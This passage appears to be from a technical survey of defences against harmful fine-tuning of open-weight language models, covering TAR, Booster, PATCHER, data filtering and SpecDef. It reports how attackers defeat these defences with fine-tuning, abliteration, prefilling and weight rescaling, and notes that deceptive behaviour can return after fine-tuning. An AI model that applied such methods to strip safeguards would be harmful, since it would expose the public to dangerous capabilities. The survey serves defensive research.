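On average, TAR did far better than the other methods, though it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by about 11 points. But a claim about every reachable model depends on the worst attack. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model scoring 30% or below, but six left it above 50%, including one at 68%, almost the score of the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some learning rates not used in training. They expect that developers can fix these weaknesses.

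The refusal version achieved much less. After five fine-tuning attacks, the defended model answered 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The defense also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) also reduced the number of fine-tuning steps they claimed their safeguards could withstand. They claimed thousands in the abstract of an earlier version and up to 5,000 in its introduction, but hundreds in the published abstract. The published paper cites a critique by Qi, Wei and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and thanks five of the critique's authors for discussions.

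In that critique, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that these small changes to the attack were enough to overturn the original conclusions. An attacker who ran the attack more than once would try several of them anyway.

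### Four models of the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found four basic designs. All four keep an ordinary training loss, L_align, which rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well. They differ in how they account for a future attacker. The table omits some weighting terms from the formulas for simplicity.

| Loss | Examples | Assumption about the attacker |
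|---|---|---|
| Largest L_align(θ + δ) over allowed changes δ | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | Makes only a limited change |
| L_align(θ) − β L_harm(θ) + α R(θ) | RepNoise | Depends on the internal patterns present at release |
| L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Behaves like the short simulated attack |
| L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD | Cannot gain harmful skill without triggering a loss of ability |

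Vaccine trains the model to refuse while adding the most damaging small changes to its activations. VAA applies such changes to the weights instead, and gives extra attention to the safety examples that the model currently handles worst. Both methods aim to keep the model safe under small changes, as in the certified ball around Qwen2.5-7B, but neither provides a certificate.

RepNoise trains the model so that harmful text produces activations that look like random noise. This leaves less structure for an attacker to exploit through gradients, at least at the released weights. As the attacker continues training, the weights change and new structure can form.

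Booster simulates a single harmful update and penalises the model for any resulting drop in its loss on harmful answers. CTRAP also simulates one update, but it trains the attacked model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, so that harmful training can go ahead but ruins the model.

SEAM and SDD have the same aim and don't simulate an attack. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent, unrelated text, so that undoing this habit should also damage its ability to follow instructions. SEAM trains the gradients for harmful and harmless data to point in opposing directions. Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the harmless one is (−0.5, 0.8). A small update of size η that lowers the harmful loss changes the harmless loss by

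−η × (1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.8) = +0.5η

so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. But an attacker can also train on ordinary data. The two gradients add up to (0.5, 0.8), and a step against that sum lowers the harmful loss by 0.5η and the harmless loss by 0.39η. The trap closes completely only if the gradients are exactly opposite, and they would have to stay that way as the weights change.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four designs share this weakness. The developer installs the protection once, and nothing maintains it while someone else trains the model.

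### Training for longer

The researchers tested the argument by applying six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run lasted 3,375 updates, or three passes through the data. They saved 21 checkpoints per run and scored each with StrongREJECT on 1,000 harmful requests and on 600 general questions.

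All 72 models were more harmful after further training than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, but the smallest rise was 0.022, so comparing the models with undefended ones is more informative than counting how many became more harmful. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, over the same stretch as in the undefended model, so the defences didn't delay the rise much either.

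Sometimes the attack also restored lost general ability. Llama-2 scored 0.451 on the general questions after Vaccine. Harmful training at the highest learning rate then raised that score to 0.537 and harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393.

The exception was VAA on Zephyr, whose harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. This defended model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on general ability compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, and its score fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues don't know whether it would withstand a longer attack.

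In other runs, harmful behaviour returned only when the model also lost general ability. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while the general score fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of 13%. TAMPERBENCH's 10% limit on such losses would exclude that final model, though an earlier checkpoint from the same run might qualify. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness ended at 0.241, but the general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would have little use for the model.

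These runs used one random seed and one harmful dataset, and they tested no defence like RepNoise. Their training schedule also started with very small updates, so the early checkpoints don't show how quickly a hurried attacker could succeed.

### Searching for the best attack

An attacker can also look for better training settings instead of training longer. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP biology questions at several learning rates. The table gives the average number of updates each model needed to score above 60%. It includes SAM-unlearning in its original form, as a method for removing knowledge.

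| Model | Starting score | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| SAM-unlearning | 28% | not reached in 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

A tester who used only the lowest rate would report that TAR withstood 510 updates, since its score had barely moved from 29%. The hitting time over the whole set of attacks is the smallest number in each row, which is 66 updates for TAR and 10 for the undefended model. TAR therefore increased the number of updates an attacker needs more than sixfold, but 66 is still very few.

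Hossain and colleagues searched more widely. Their 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had defended and published. One of these, TAR, cut the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack. About 8 points of its deficit came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

They then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion weights. Booster and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to below 0.1, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The defences used the default settings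 from their original papers, so careful tuning might have helped.

Hossain and colleagues tested that possibility with Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned both against a weak attack, limited to 64 updates on data that was only 2% harmful, and then searched again for the best attack on the tuned models. Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, no version of either defence reduced the score below 0.82.

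### Longer simulated attacks

If defences fail because they simulate attacks that are too short, the obvious fix is to simulate longer ones. This takes a lot of compute for TAR, which calculates fresh attacks for each update to the released weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a method that needs less compute.

PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 updates and records the total change in the weights, δ. It keeps δ fixed for the next 1,000 defensive updates, which minimise

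α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

Here L_safe is the loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack added to its weights. PATCHER then calculates a new δ and repeats the process, 15 times in all. This takes 4,500 attack updates, whereas a fresh 300-update attack for each of the 15,000 defensive updates would take 4.5 million.

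The paper supports the design with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient, relative to the gradient that would be right for the real attack:

error ≤ η × (M₋ × T_real + M₊ × G × (T_real − T_sim)) + smaller terms

T_real and T_sim are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, η is the learning rate, and the other symbols measure how sharply the losses curve and how large their gradients are. Reusing δ adds only to the smaller terms. The bound gives a reason to simulate longer attacks, but it doesn't explain the results very well. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 updates greatly improved protection against a 2,000-update attack, even though the gap between the two lengths shrank only from 1,950 to 1,700. Lengthening it beyond 300 helped little. The bound also assumes that the real attacker uses the defender's harmful data.

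That assumption matters in practice. The attack in the main experiments trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, for 2,000 updates on a mix of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table shows the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that the attacked models answered harmfully.

| Source of the attacker's harmful data | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
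| BeaverTails, also used in the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER clearly improves on ordinary safety training when the attacker's data resemble the defender's. It was barely better against the Toxic-DPO data, which an attacker is free to choose, and its protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in these tests but helped in other teams' tests, so its performance may depend heavily on its setup.

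The paper also tests PATCHER with other attack lengths, proportions of harmful data and model sizes, and against attackers who adapt to the defence. It reports that PATCHER stays effective across a range of scenarios. As a side effect, the defence also made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts. One automated jailbreak attack succeeded 15.0% of the time against the PATCHER model and 53.5% of the time against the model with ordinary safety training.

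### Attacks that skip the training

All these defences target attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration and prefilling (starting the model's answer with a few compliant words). Neither requires training, so neither triggers a defence like SEAM's, which damages a model only when someone trains it on harmful data.

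On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the undefended model answered 13% of harmful BeaverTails requests, the SEAM version 2% and the TAR version 5%. After abliteration, the rates were 85%, 73% and 26%, respectively. Prefilling alone had a much smaller effect, raising SEAM's rate to 6% and TAR's to 9%. Prefilling leaves the weights unchanged, so those results describe the original checkpoint rather than models derived from it.

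Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version answered it, which gives a higher rate than any single descendant's. When they used separate requests to pick one version in advance, SEAM's rate was 58% and TAR's was 6%. TAR's apparent strength is uncertain, however. On HarmBench, another set of requests, one table lists its rate after the full search as 33% and another as 77%. In a later experiment on BeaverTails, the rate was 83%. The TAR model had also lost about 20 points on MMLU.

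*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found the same weakness in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into its pre-training. Manipulating prompts and suppressing refusal directions substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, internal activations and weights before release.

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a repair, Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which simulates the edit as TAR simulates fine-tuning. At every training step, ART tries the edit on each layer and selects the layer where it makes harmful answers most likely. It then updates the original weights to make those answers less likely after the edit, while a second loss keeps the unedited model refusing.

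| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct version | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART protected against the edit it simulated but did nothing against fine-tuning, so Kuo and colleagues recommend combining it with other defences. Even with the combination, the model answered 67% of harmful requests after abliteration. On a smaller model, ART alone also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence that only suppresses harmful answers will stay vulnerable while the model still has the knowledge needed to produce them, which is the main argument for filtering that knowledge out of the training data.

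### Claims these defences could support

The evidence rules out a general claim that a defended model's descendants stay safe, but it can support narrower claims about delay. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for a few dozen updates, on data that might include some bad examples, is in roughly the position of Hossain and colleagues' weak attacker. For such a user, the drop from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B would be a real benefit. Another defence they tested, CRL, reduced the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against malicious attacks. These results suit a verdict limited to a stated model, number of updates and kind of data.

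Delay is less useful against a determined attacker, who can search for the fastest attack. The learning-rate sweep showed that TAR does not protect biology knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B for 100 updates. A claim of at least 66 updates would be consistent with the sweep, but an attack that needed fewer would disprove it.

Defences meant to ruin an attacked model call for a different claim, which allows for either outcome. For every descendant θ′ within the budget,

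H(θ′) ≤ h, or U(θ′) < (1 − δ) × U(θ₀)

so each descendant is either no more harmful than a stated level h or has lost more than a share δ of its ability (δ here is the allowed loss, as in the definition of the reachable set, not PATCHER's change in the weights). The score U(θ₀) should come from the model before the developer added the defence. Otherwise a developer could satisfy the claim by damaging the model in advance. VAA on Zephyr comes closest to meeting it, with harmfulness of at most 0.069 in every checkpoint saved from three attacks. That is still a test of 63 checkpoints from one kind of attack, and the defence itself had already cost the model more than a third of its general score.

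Even a proof of this claim would leave a gap, because an attacker may not need the altered model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues point out that an attacker can send harmful requests to the altered model and everything else to the original.

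## Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

A model that never learned how to make a virus more transmissible should be harder to turn into a dangerous model than one trained to hide that knowledge. An attacker who removes its refusals still has to teach it the missing knowledge, which should take more data and training than recovering hidden knowledge.

Developers can try to keep a model ignorant of dangerous subjects by filtering out documents about them before pre-training. In the main test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons, and then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed.

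### How the filter worked

The researchers had a large language model extract key terms from about 24,500 documents on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The filter's first stage kept every document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pre-training documents. In the second stage, a small classifier read the rest and decided which to remove. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

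They also tried a cruder "strong filter", which skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two listed terms. It cut 8.4% of the pre-training documents.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so even that model was fairly weak. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, well above chance. To measure knowledge rather than test-taking strategy, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so the model could not compare the options.

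On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not decline. They still beat chance on multiple-choice questions, and they did slightly worse than models protected by circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

### Ten thousand updates

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking once attackers could fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 305 million tokens of biology text over about 10,000 updates, twice with LoRA and twice with all the weights. O'Brien (2026) writes on the forum LessWrong that the filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. The paper reports that filtering increased resistance by more than a factor of ten over post-training defences.

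Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these runs with all the weights would still cost only about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 updates can run thousands, but argue that getting good data would be the real obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

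### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked models each one with and without the scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

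The released checkpoint already has this weakness, because an attacker can put a document in a prompt without modifying the model. Even if a developer certified that no model reachable within 10,000 updates knows much about pathogens, the certification would establish little about the safety of a model with a search tool.

### Unlearning and relearning

A developer who uses unlearning instead of filtering lets the model learn the material first, and often changes only what it will say. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method cut one Qwen model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91%, but lowered its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The researchers conclude that the method mainly steered the model towards refusing.

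Fine-tuning on harmless text can help to tell hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. A model that never saw some material should not learn it from unrelated text, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover material this way. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This may be their paper's most useful result for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

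The advantage over unlearning is smaller in some other experiments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. They removed either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases inside them. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing only the words and phrases hurt predictions of medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute, while removing whole documents hurt them as much as a cut of about 30-fold.

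These figures describe the models before any attack. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random pattern. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

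Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar test and added their own method. After every 50 ordinary pre-training updates, they made one update that raised the model's loss on medical documents. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to make a model with about a billion weights match an unfiltered one.

| Protection | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
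| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2,090,000 |

DETER raised the number of training tokens needed twentyfold, from 100,000 with document filtering to 2.09 million, but that is only 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. At the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, 2.09 million tokens would fill about 64 updates, and 100,000 would fill about three.

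The two results, three updates and 10,000, are hard to reconcile. The studies used different models, subjects and filters, but the difference in what they measured probably matters most. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical prose as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can get better at that by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. Anyone who claims that filtering "resists fine-tuning" therefore needs to specify which skill the attacker is trying to recover.

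### Rescaling the filtered model

EleutherAI's model card *deep ignorance unfiltered* describes a suite of 18 *Deep Ignorance* models. The models are public, so other researchers can attack the same checkpoints. Rosati and colleagues did so in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance*. They used the rescaling trick for attention, multiplying every query weight by a number α and dividing every key weight by α, which leaves a model's outputs unchanged.

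The researchers compared the strongly filtered model with the unfiltered one. Each attack trained all the weights on 1,172 WMDP biology questions, in batches of four, for 293 updates of plain gradient descent. They kept another 100 questions for testing and repeated each attack three times with the examples in a different order.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
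|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it slower to learn than the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's original resistance was an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model, and that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

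The experiment supports part of this. It shows that slow learning under one fixed attack is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because a model that has it can learn just as slowly. It doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

On held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge, rescaling reduced the unfiltered model's lead from 14.7 points to 6. That is six questions out of 100, and the filtered model's score varied by about 5 points between runs, so the remaining difference could be real or mostly chance. The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues tried α = 8 on the filtered model but not on the unfiltered one, which might have sped up too. An attacker would use the best setting for each model, and nobody has measured the gap with those settings.

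Rosati and colleagues trained on exam questions and answers from the full WMDP set, where choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the filtered model may have gained some of its accuracy by learning such shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text and removed the questions most open to guessing.

The attack was about a thirtieth as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and it used a single learning rate. An attacker using another optimiser might gain either more or less from rescaling. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget" in one passage, but their introduction is less cautious. A fair test would search over scales, learning rates and optimisers for both models, and run for thousands of updates on questions that test knowledge.

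### Zero information, one update

Rosati and colleagues' mathematical argument does not depend on that experiment. They ask whether a developer could certify slow recovery by showing that a model contains no information about the harmful task. They measure that information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not help you predict another.

Consider a model with one weight, a, that computes a·x. The input x is either 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the correct answer is x itself. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. For an attacker who trains it on correct examples, the loss is

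L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one update with a learning rate of 1 gives

a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The same example applies to filtering. Suppose the model has another weight, which it uses for a harmless task, and the developer trains only that weight, on harmless data. The released weights are then independent of the excluded data, but the attacker still needs only one update to make the model right every time.

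A certificate based only on mutual information must give the same number of updates for every model with zero information, including this one. It can therefore never guarantee more than one update, which is no protection.

A small change to the example shows what the certificate ignores. Let the model compute a·b·x. With a = 0 and b = 1, it learns the task in one update. With both weights at 0, the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent never moves it. Both versions contain no information about the answer and give the same output, but one learns immediately and the other never does. (An attacker could still rescue the stuck model by nudging its weights by hand.)

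If a model trains once on a harmful example and then on many harmless ones, the later updates can almost eliminate the harmful example's effect on the model's behaviour but still leave a trace that identifies it exactly. In tests on Pythia-160M, recovery tended to be faster when the target material came late in training. The order of the training data can therefore change recovery time even if the developer removes none of it.

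The construction rules out a general guarantee, but we can infer little from it about how fast a real filtered model would learn. In the example, the input already contains the answer and the model only has to output it. But a model can't work out which mutations a particular laboratory observed unless someone supplies that fact, in training or in the prompt. Filtering may therefore give a better lower bound on the data an attacker needs than on the number of updates.

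### What the attacker has to bring

How much protection filtering gives depends on who has the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, but their other predictions were largely unaffected. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The estimate excludes the cost of finding the sequences because most are public. The cost of fine-tuning rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models.

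A model may also learn part of a filtered subject from related subjects. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. A simple classifier trained on Evo 2's activations could predict how mutations affect a virus and how virulent it is, about as well as one trained on the activations of an unfiltered model. Maiwald and colleagues found less of this, since their models seemed to need data from a viral family to predict its sequences well.

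When the University of Oxford announced the *Deep Ignorance* study, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That was too strong, given the paper's own results with abstracts in the prompt. There seems to be no direct reply to Rosati and colleagues, but O'Brien has since become more critical of the work for other reasons. In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". The paper had suggested that someone able to find dangerous documents would gain little from a model that reads them. O'Brien no longer finds this convincing, because AI agents now do much of the work that comes after the reading.

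Filtering is still useful. Ordinary fine-tuning does not undo it, and edits such as abliteration should expose little dangerous knowledge. An attacker has to find good data and train the model on it, or supply the data each time they use the model. A developer could reasonably claim this about models derived from a filtered one, provided the attacker doesn't merge it with a model that has the knowledge.

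The claim would not extend to a model's character. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts because those come from a small share of documents. They suspect it does not work for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm, because a model can show these without special knowledge. Removing bad tendencies after training has not lasted either. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can bring deceptive behaviour back.

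## Slowing fine-tuning by changing curvature

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need some minimum number of updates to restore it, because that number also depends on how the weights respond to training. Rosati and colleagues try to control that response directly in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the paper whose learning-rate sweep broke TAR and other earlier defences. They change a model's weights so that ordinary fine-tuning ruins the model, but they also prove that a skilled attacker can reverse the change.

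### Why steep curvature forces small steps

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. A gradient descent step follows the slope at the current weights, so it overshoots if the slope changes quickly. The smoothness constant L (here not the loss) is the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. On a bowl-shaped loss, the largest learning rate that doesn't overshoot is 1/L. Above 2/L, each update leaves the weights further from the minimum in the most curved direction.

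One steep direction slows down all the others. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is

½(L × u² + v²)

At a learning rate of 1/L, u reaches its best value in one update, but v covers only 1/L of its remaining distance with each update. Getting v 99% of the way takes 44 updates if L is 10 and about 46,000 if L is 10,000.

Rosati and colleagues rely on two classical results. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Gradient descent brings the size of the gradient down to ε within

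(L × D)² / ε²

updates. Nesterov's method, which has the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients on bowl-shaped losses, brings the loss to within ε of its minimum in

√(2L × D² / ε) − 1

updates. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by about 100.

A defender could also try to increase D, but this is hard because a pre-trained model is already close to weights that do well on most tasks. Trapping the attacker's fine-tuning in a bad local minimum is no easier, because such minima are rare and hard to find, and noise in training can move a model out of them. The remaining option is to increase L.

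Like most theorems about training, these give a number of updates that is always enough, whereas a certificate needs the fewest that could be enough. The limit on the learning rate is the stronger part of the argument, but tests are needed to show how much it matters in a real model.

### How the weights set the curvature

A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. Its singular values are the stretching factors, and the largest, σ₁, is the most it can stretch any input. These factors affect curvature. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by three weights in turn, a, b and c. The output changes by b·c·x for each unit change in a, and that rate changes by b·x for each unit change in c. If b is 10,000, small changes to a and c together change the output a lot.

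The theorem generalises this to whole matrices. Let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights, whose largest singular value is never more than L. For a weight matrix W between two other layers,

σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(W) × σ(C) × overlap

Here A and C depend on the data and the other layers, and the overlap, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the matrices' stretching directions align. If the overlap is zero, the bound is also zero and guarantees nothing. Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on tiny networks, averaging over 30 random starts. In a three-layer network with σ₁(W) set to 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value averaged 580. The theorem describes the curvature of the network's output, which controls the curvature of the loss mainly while the model is still far from fitting the attacker's data.

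### SpecDef

Their method, Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a large number α. It then inserts an extra layer next to each matrix to shrink the same directions by the same factor, so the model's outputs don't change. This time, the defender is the one using the rescaling symmetry. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B takes under 15 seconds.

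Suppose a model has one weight, 3, and an input of 1. With α = 10,000, SpecDef replaces the weight with 30,000 and multiplies the result by a second weight of 0.0001, so the output is still 3. An attacker trains the model to output 4, using plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.000001. The gradient for the second weight is −30,000, so one step moves that weight from 0.0001 to 0.0301, and the output jumps to about 903. In the original model, one step at the same rate would have moved the weight from 3 to 3.000001.

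Training would be stable here at a learning rate of about 0.000000001, but most weights in a large network have ordinary curvature and would barely move at that rate. Many language models learn nothing at rates below 0.000001, so the developer raises α until any rate high enough for the model to learn also makes training unstable.

### Tests on language models

The main test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned dangerous biology. SpecDef inflated the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The attacker then trained on WMDP biology questions for up to 510 updates, stopping early if the model's accuracy passed 60% or the model collapsed, meaning its perplexity on ordinary text had doubled. The model scored about 20% before the attack. The table gives averages over three runs.

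| Learning rate | Updates to pass 60%, no SpecDef | Final score, α = 1,000 | Final score, α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 | 42% | 20% |
| 0.000005 | 33 | 28% | 22% |
| 0.00001 | 26 | 24% | 22% |
| 0.00003 | 33 | 22% | 19% |

With α at 10,000, every run collapsed, usually within 10 updates. With α at 1,000, every run collapsed except some at the lowest rate. Of the ten earlier methods in the same comparison, data filtering lasted longest, at 126 updates for the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model.

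The results were less consistent when the attacker trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers from BeaverTails. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model took 293 updates before more than 60% of its answers were harmful. With α at 10,000, some runs collapsed, but the others passed 60% within about 20 updates, so the defence sped up the attack in those runs. Every run collapsed at every learning rate only when α was 1,000,000.

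GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned with LoRA, showed the same pattern. At the lowest rate, the attack took 580 updates without SpecDef. With α at 1,000, the attacked models averaged 67% on the attacker's target after 16 updates, although at least one of them had collapsed. With α at 10,000, all runs collapsed. Rosati and colleagues explain that a moderate α helps the attacker because it makes gradients larger without making training unstable. A developer who chose α slightly too low would therefore release a model that is easier to corrupt than the original.

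They also tested SpecDef on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that another method had already trained not to produce nudity. Before the fine-tuning attack, the 205 test images contained 59 instances of nudity. The attack raised that to 311 without SpecDef and reduced it to zero with SpecDef. Since the model with SpecDef produced less nudity after the attack than before it, its images had probably become incoherent.

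SpecDef causes almost no loss of ability before anyone trains the model further. Even with α at one billion, scores on five tests, including MMLU, moved by at most one point. Collapse after training is acceptable if the safety claim allows each descendant to be either harmless or useless. But harmless training also causes the collapse, so a hospital that trained the model on radiology reports would ruin it too.

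The Llama tests also went no lower than a learning rate of 0.000001, the lowest at which the undefended model learns. Someone who knew about SpecDef would try lower rates as well, because the same size of change to the weights affects the output far more once they are inflated.

### Optimisers that measure curvature

Some optimisers estimate the curvature and take shorter steps where it is high. On the two-weight bowl above, an optimiser that knew the exact curvature would reach the minimum in one update, so these methods look like a natural way to counter SpecDef.

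Rosati and colleagues tried three optimizers. Every Sophia run collapsed at α = 1,000, and every AdaHessian run collapsed at α = 10,000. Muon did best. At its highest learning rate and α = 1,000, it passed 60% after an average of 140 updates, compared with 316 on the undefended model. At α = 100,000, all its runs collapsed too.

Most of the curvature that SpecDef adds involves pairs of weights moving together, so methods that estimate each weight's curvature separately can't detect it. Newton's method uses the exact Hessian, but it still depends on how quickly the Hessian changes, which SpecDef usually increases too. In a small test that allowed exact calculations, a network learned to separate two intertwined spirals of points. SpecDef lowered the best accuracy among six optimisers from 84% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

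### The limit theorem

All of this concerns attackers who train the network in the form they downloaded. Let M be the largest singular value in any of a network's n weight matrices. The theorem states that adding at most (k − 1) × n linear layers is enough to get a network with the same outputs whose largest singular value is at most

M^(1/k)

If M is a million, this is 1,000 for k = 2, 100 for k = 3 and 10 for k = 6. It falls as k grows because several modest stretches in a row can have the same effect as one enormous stretch.

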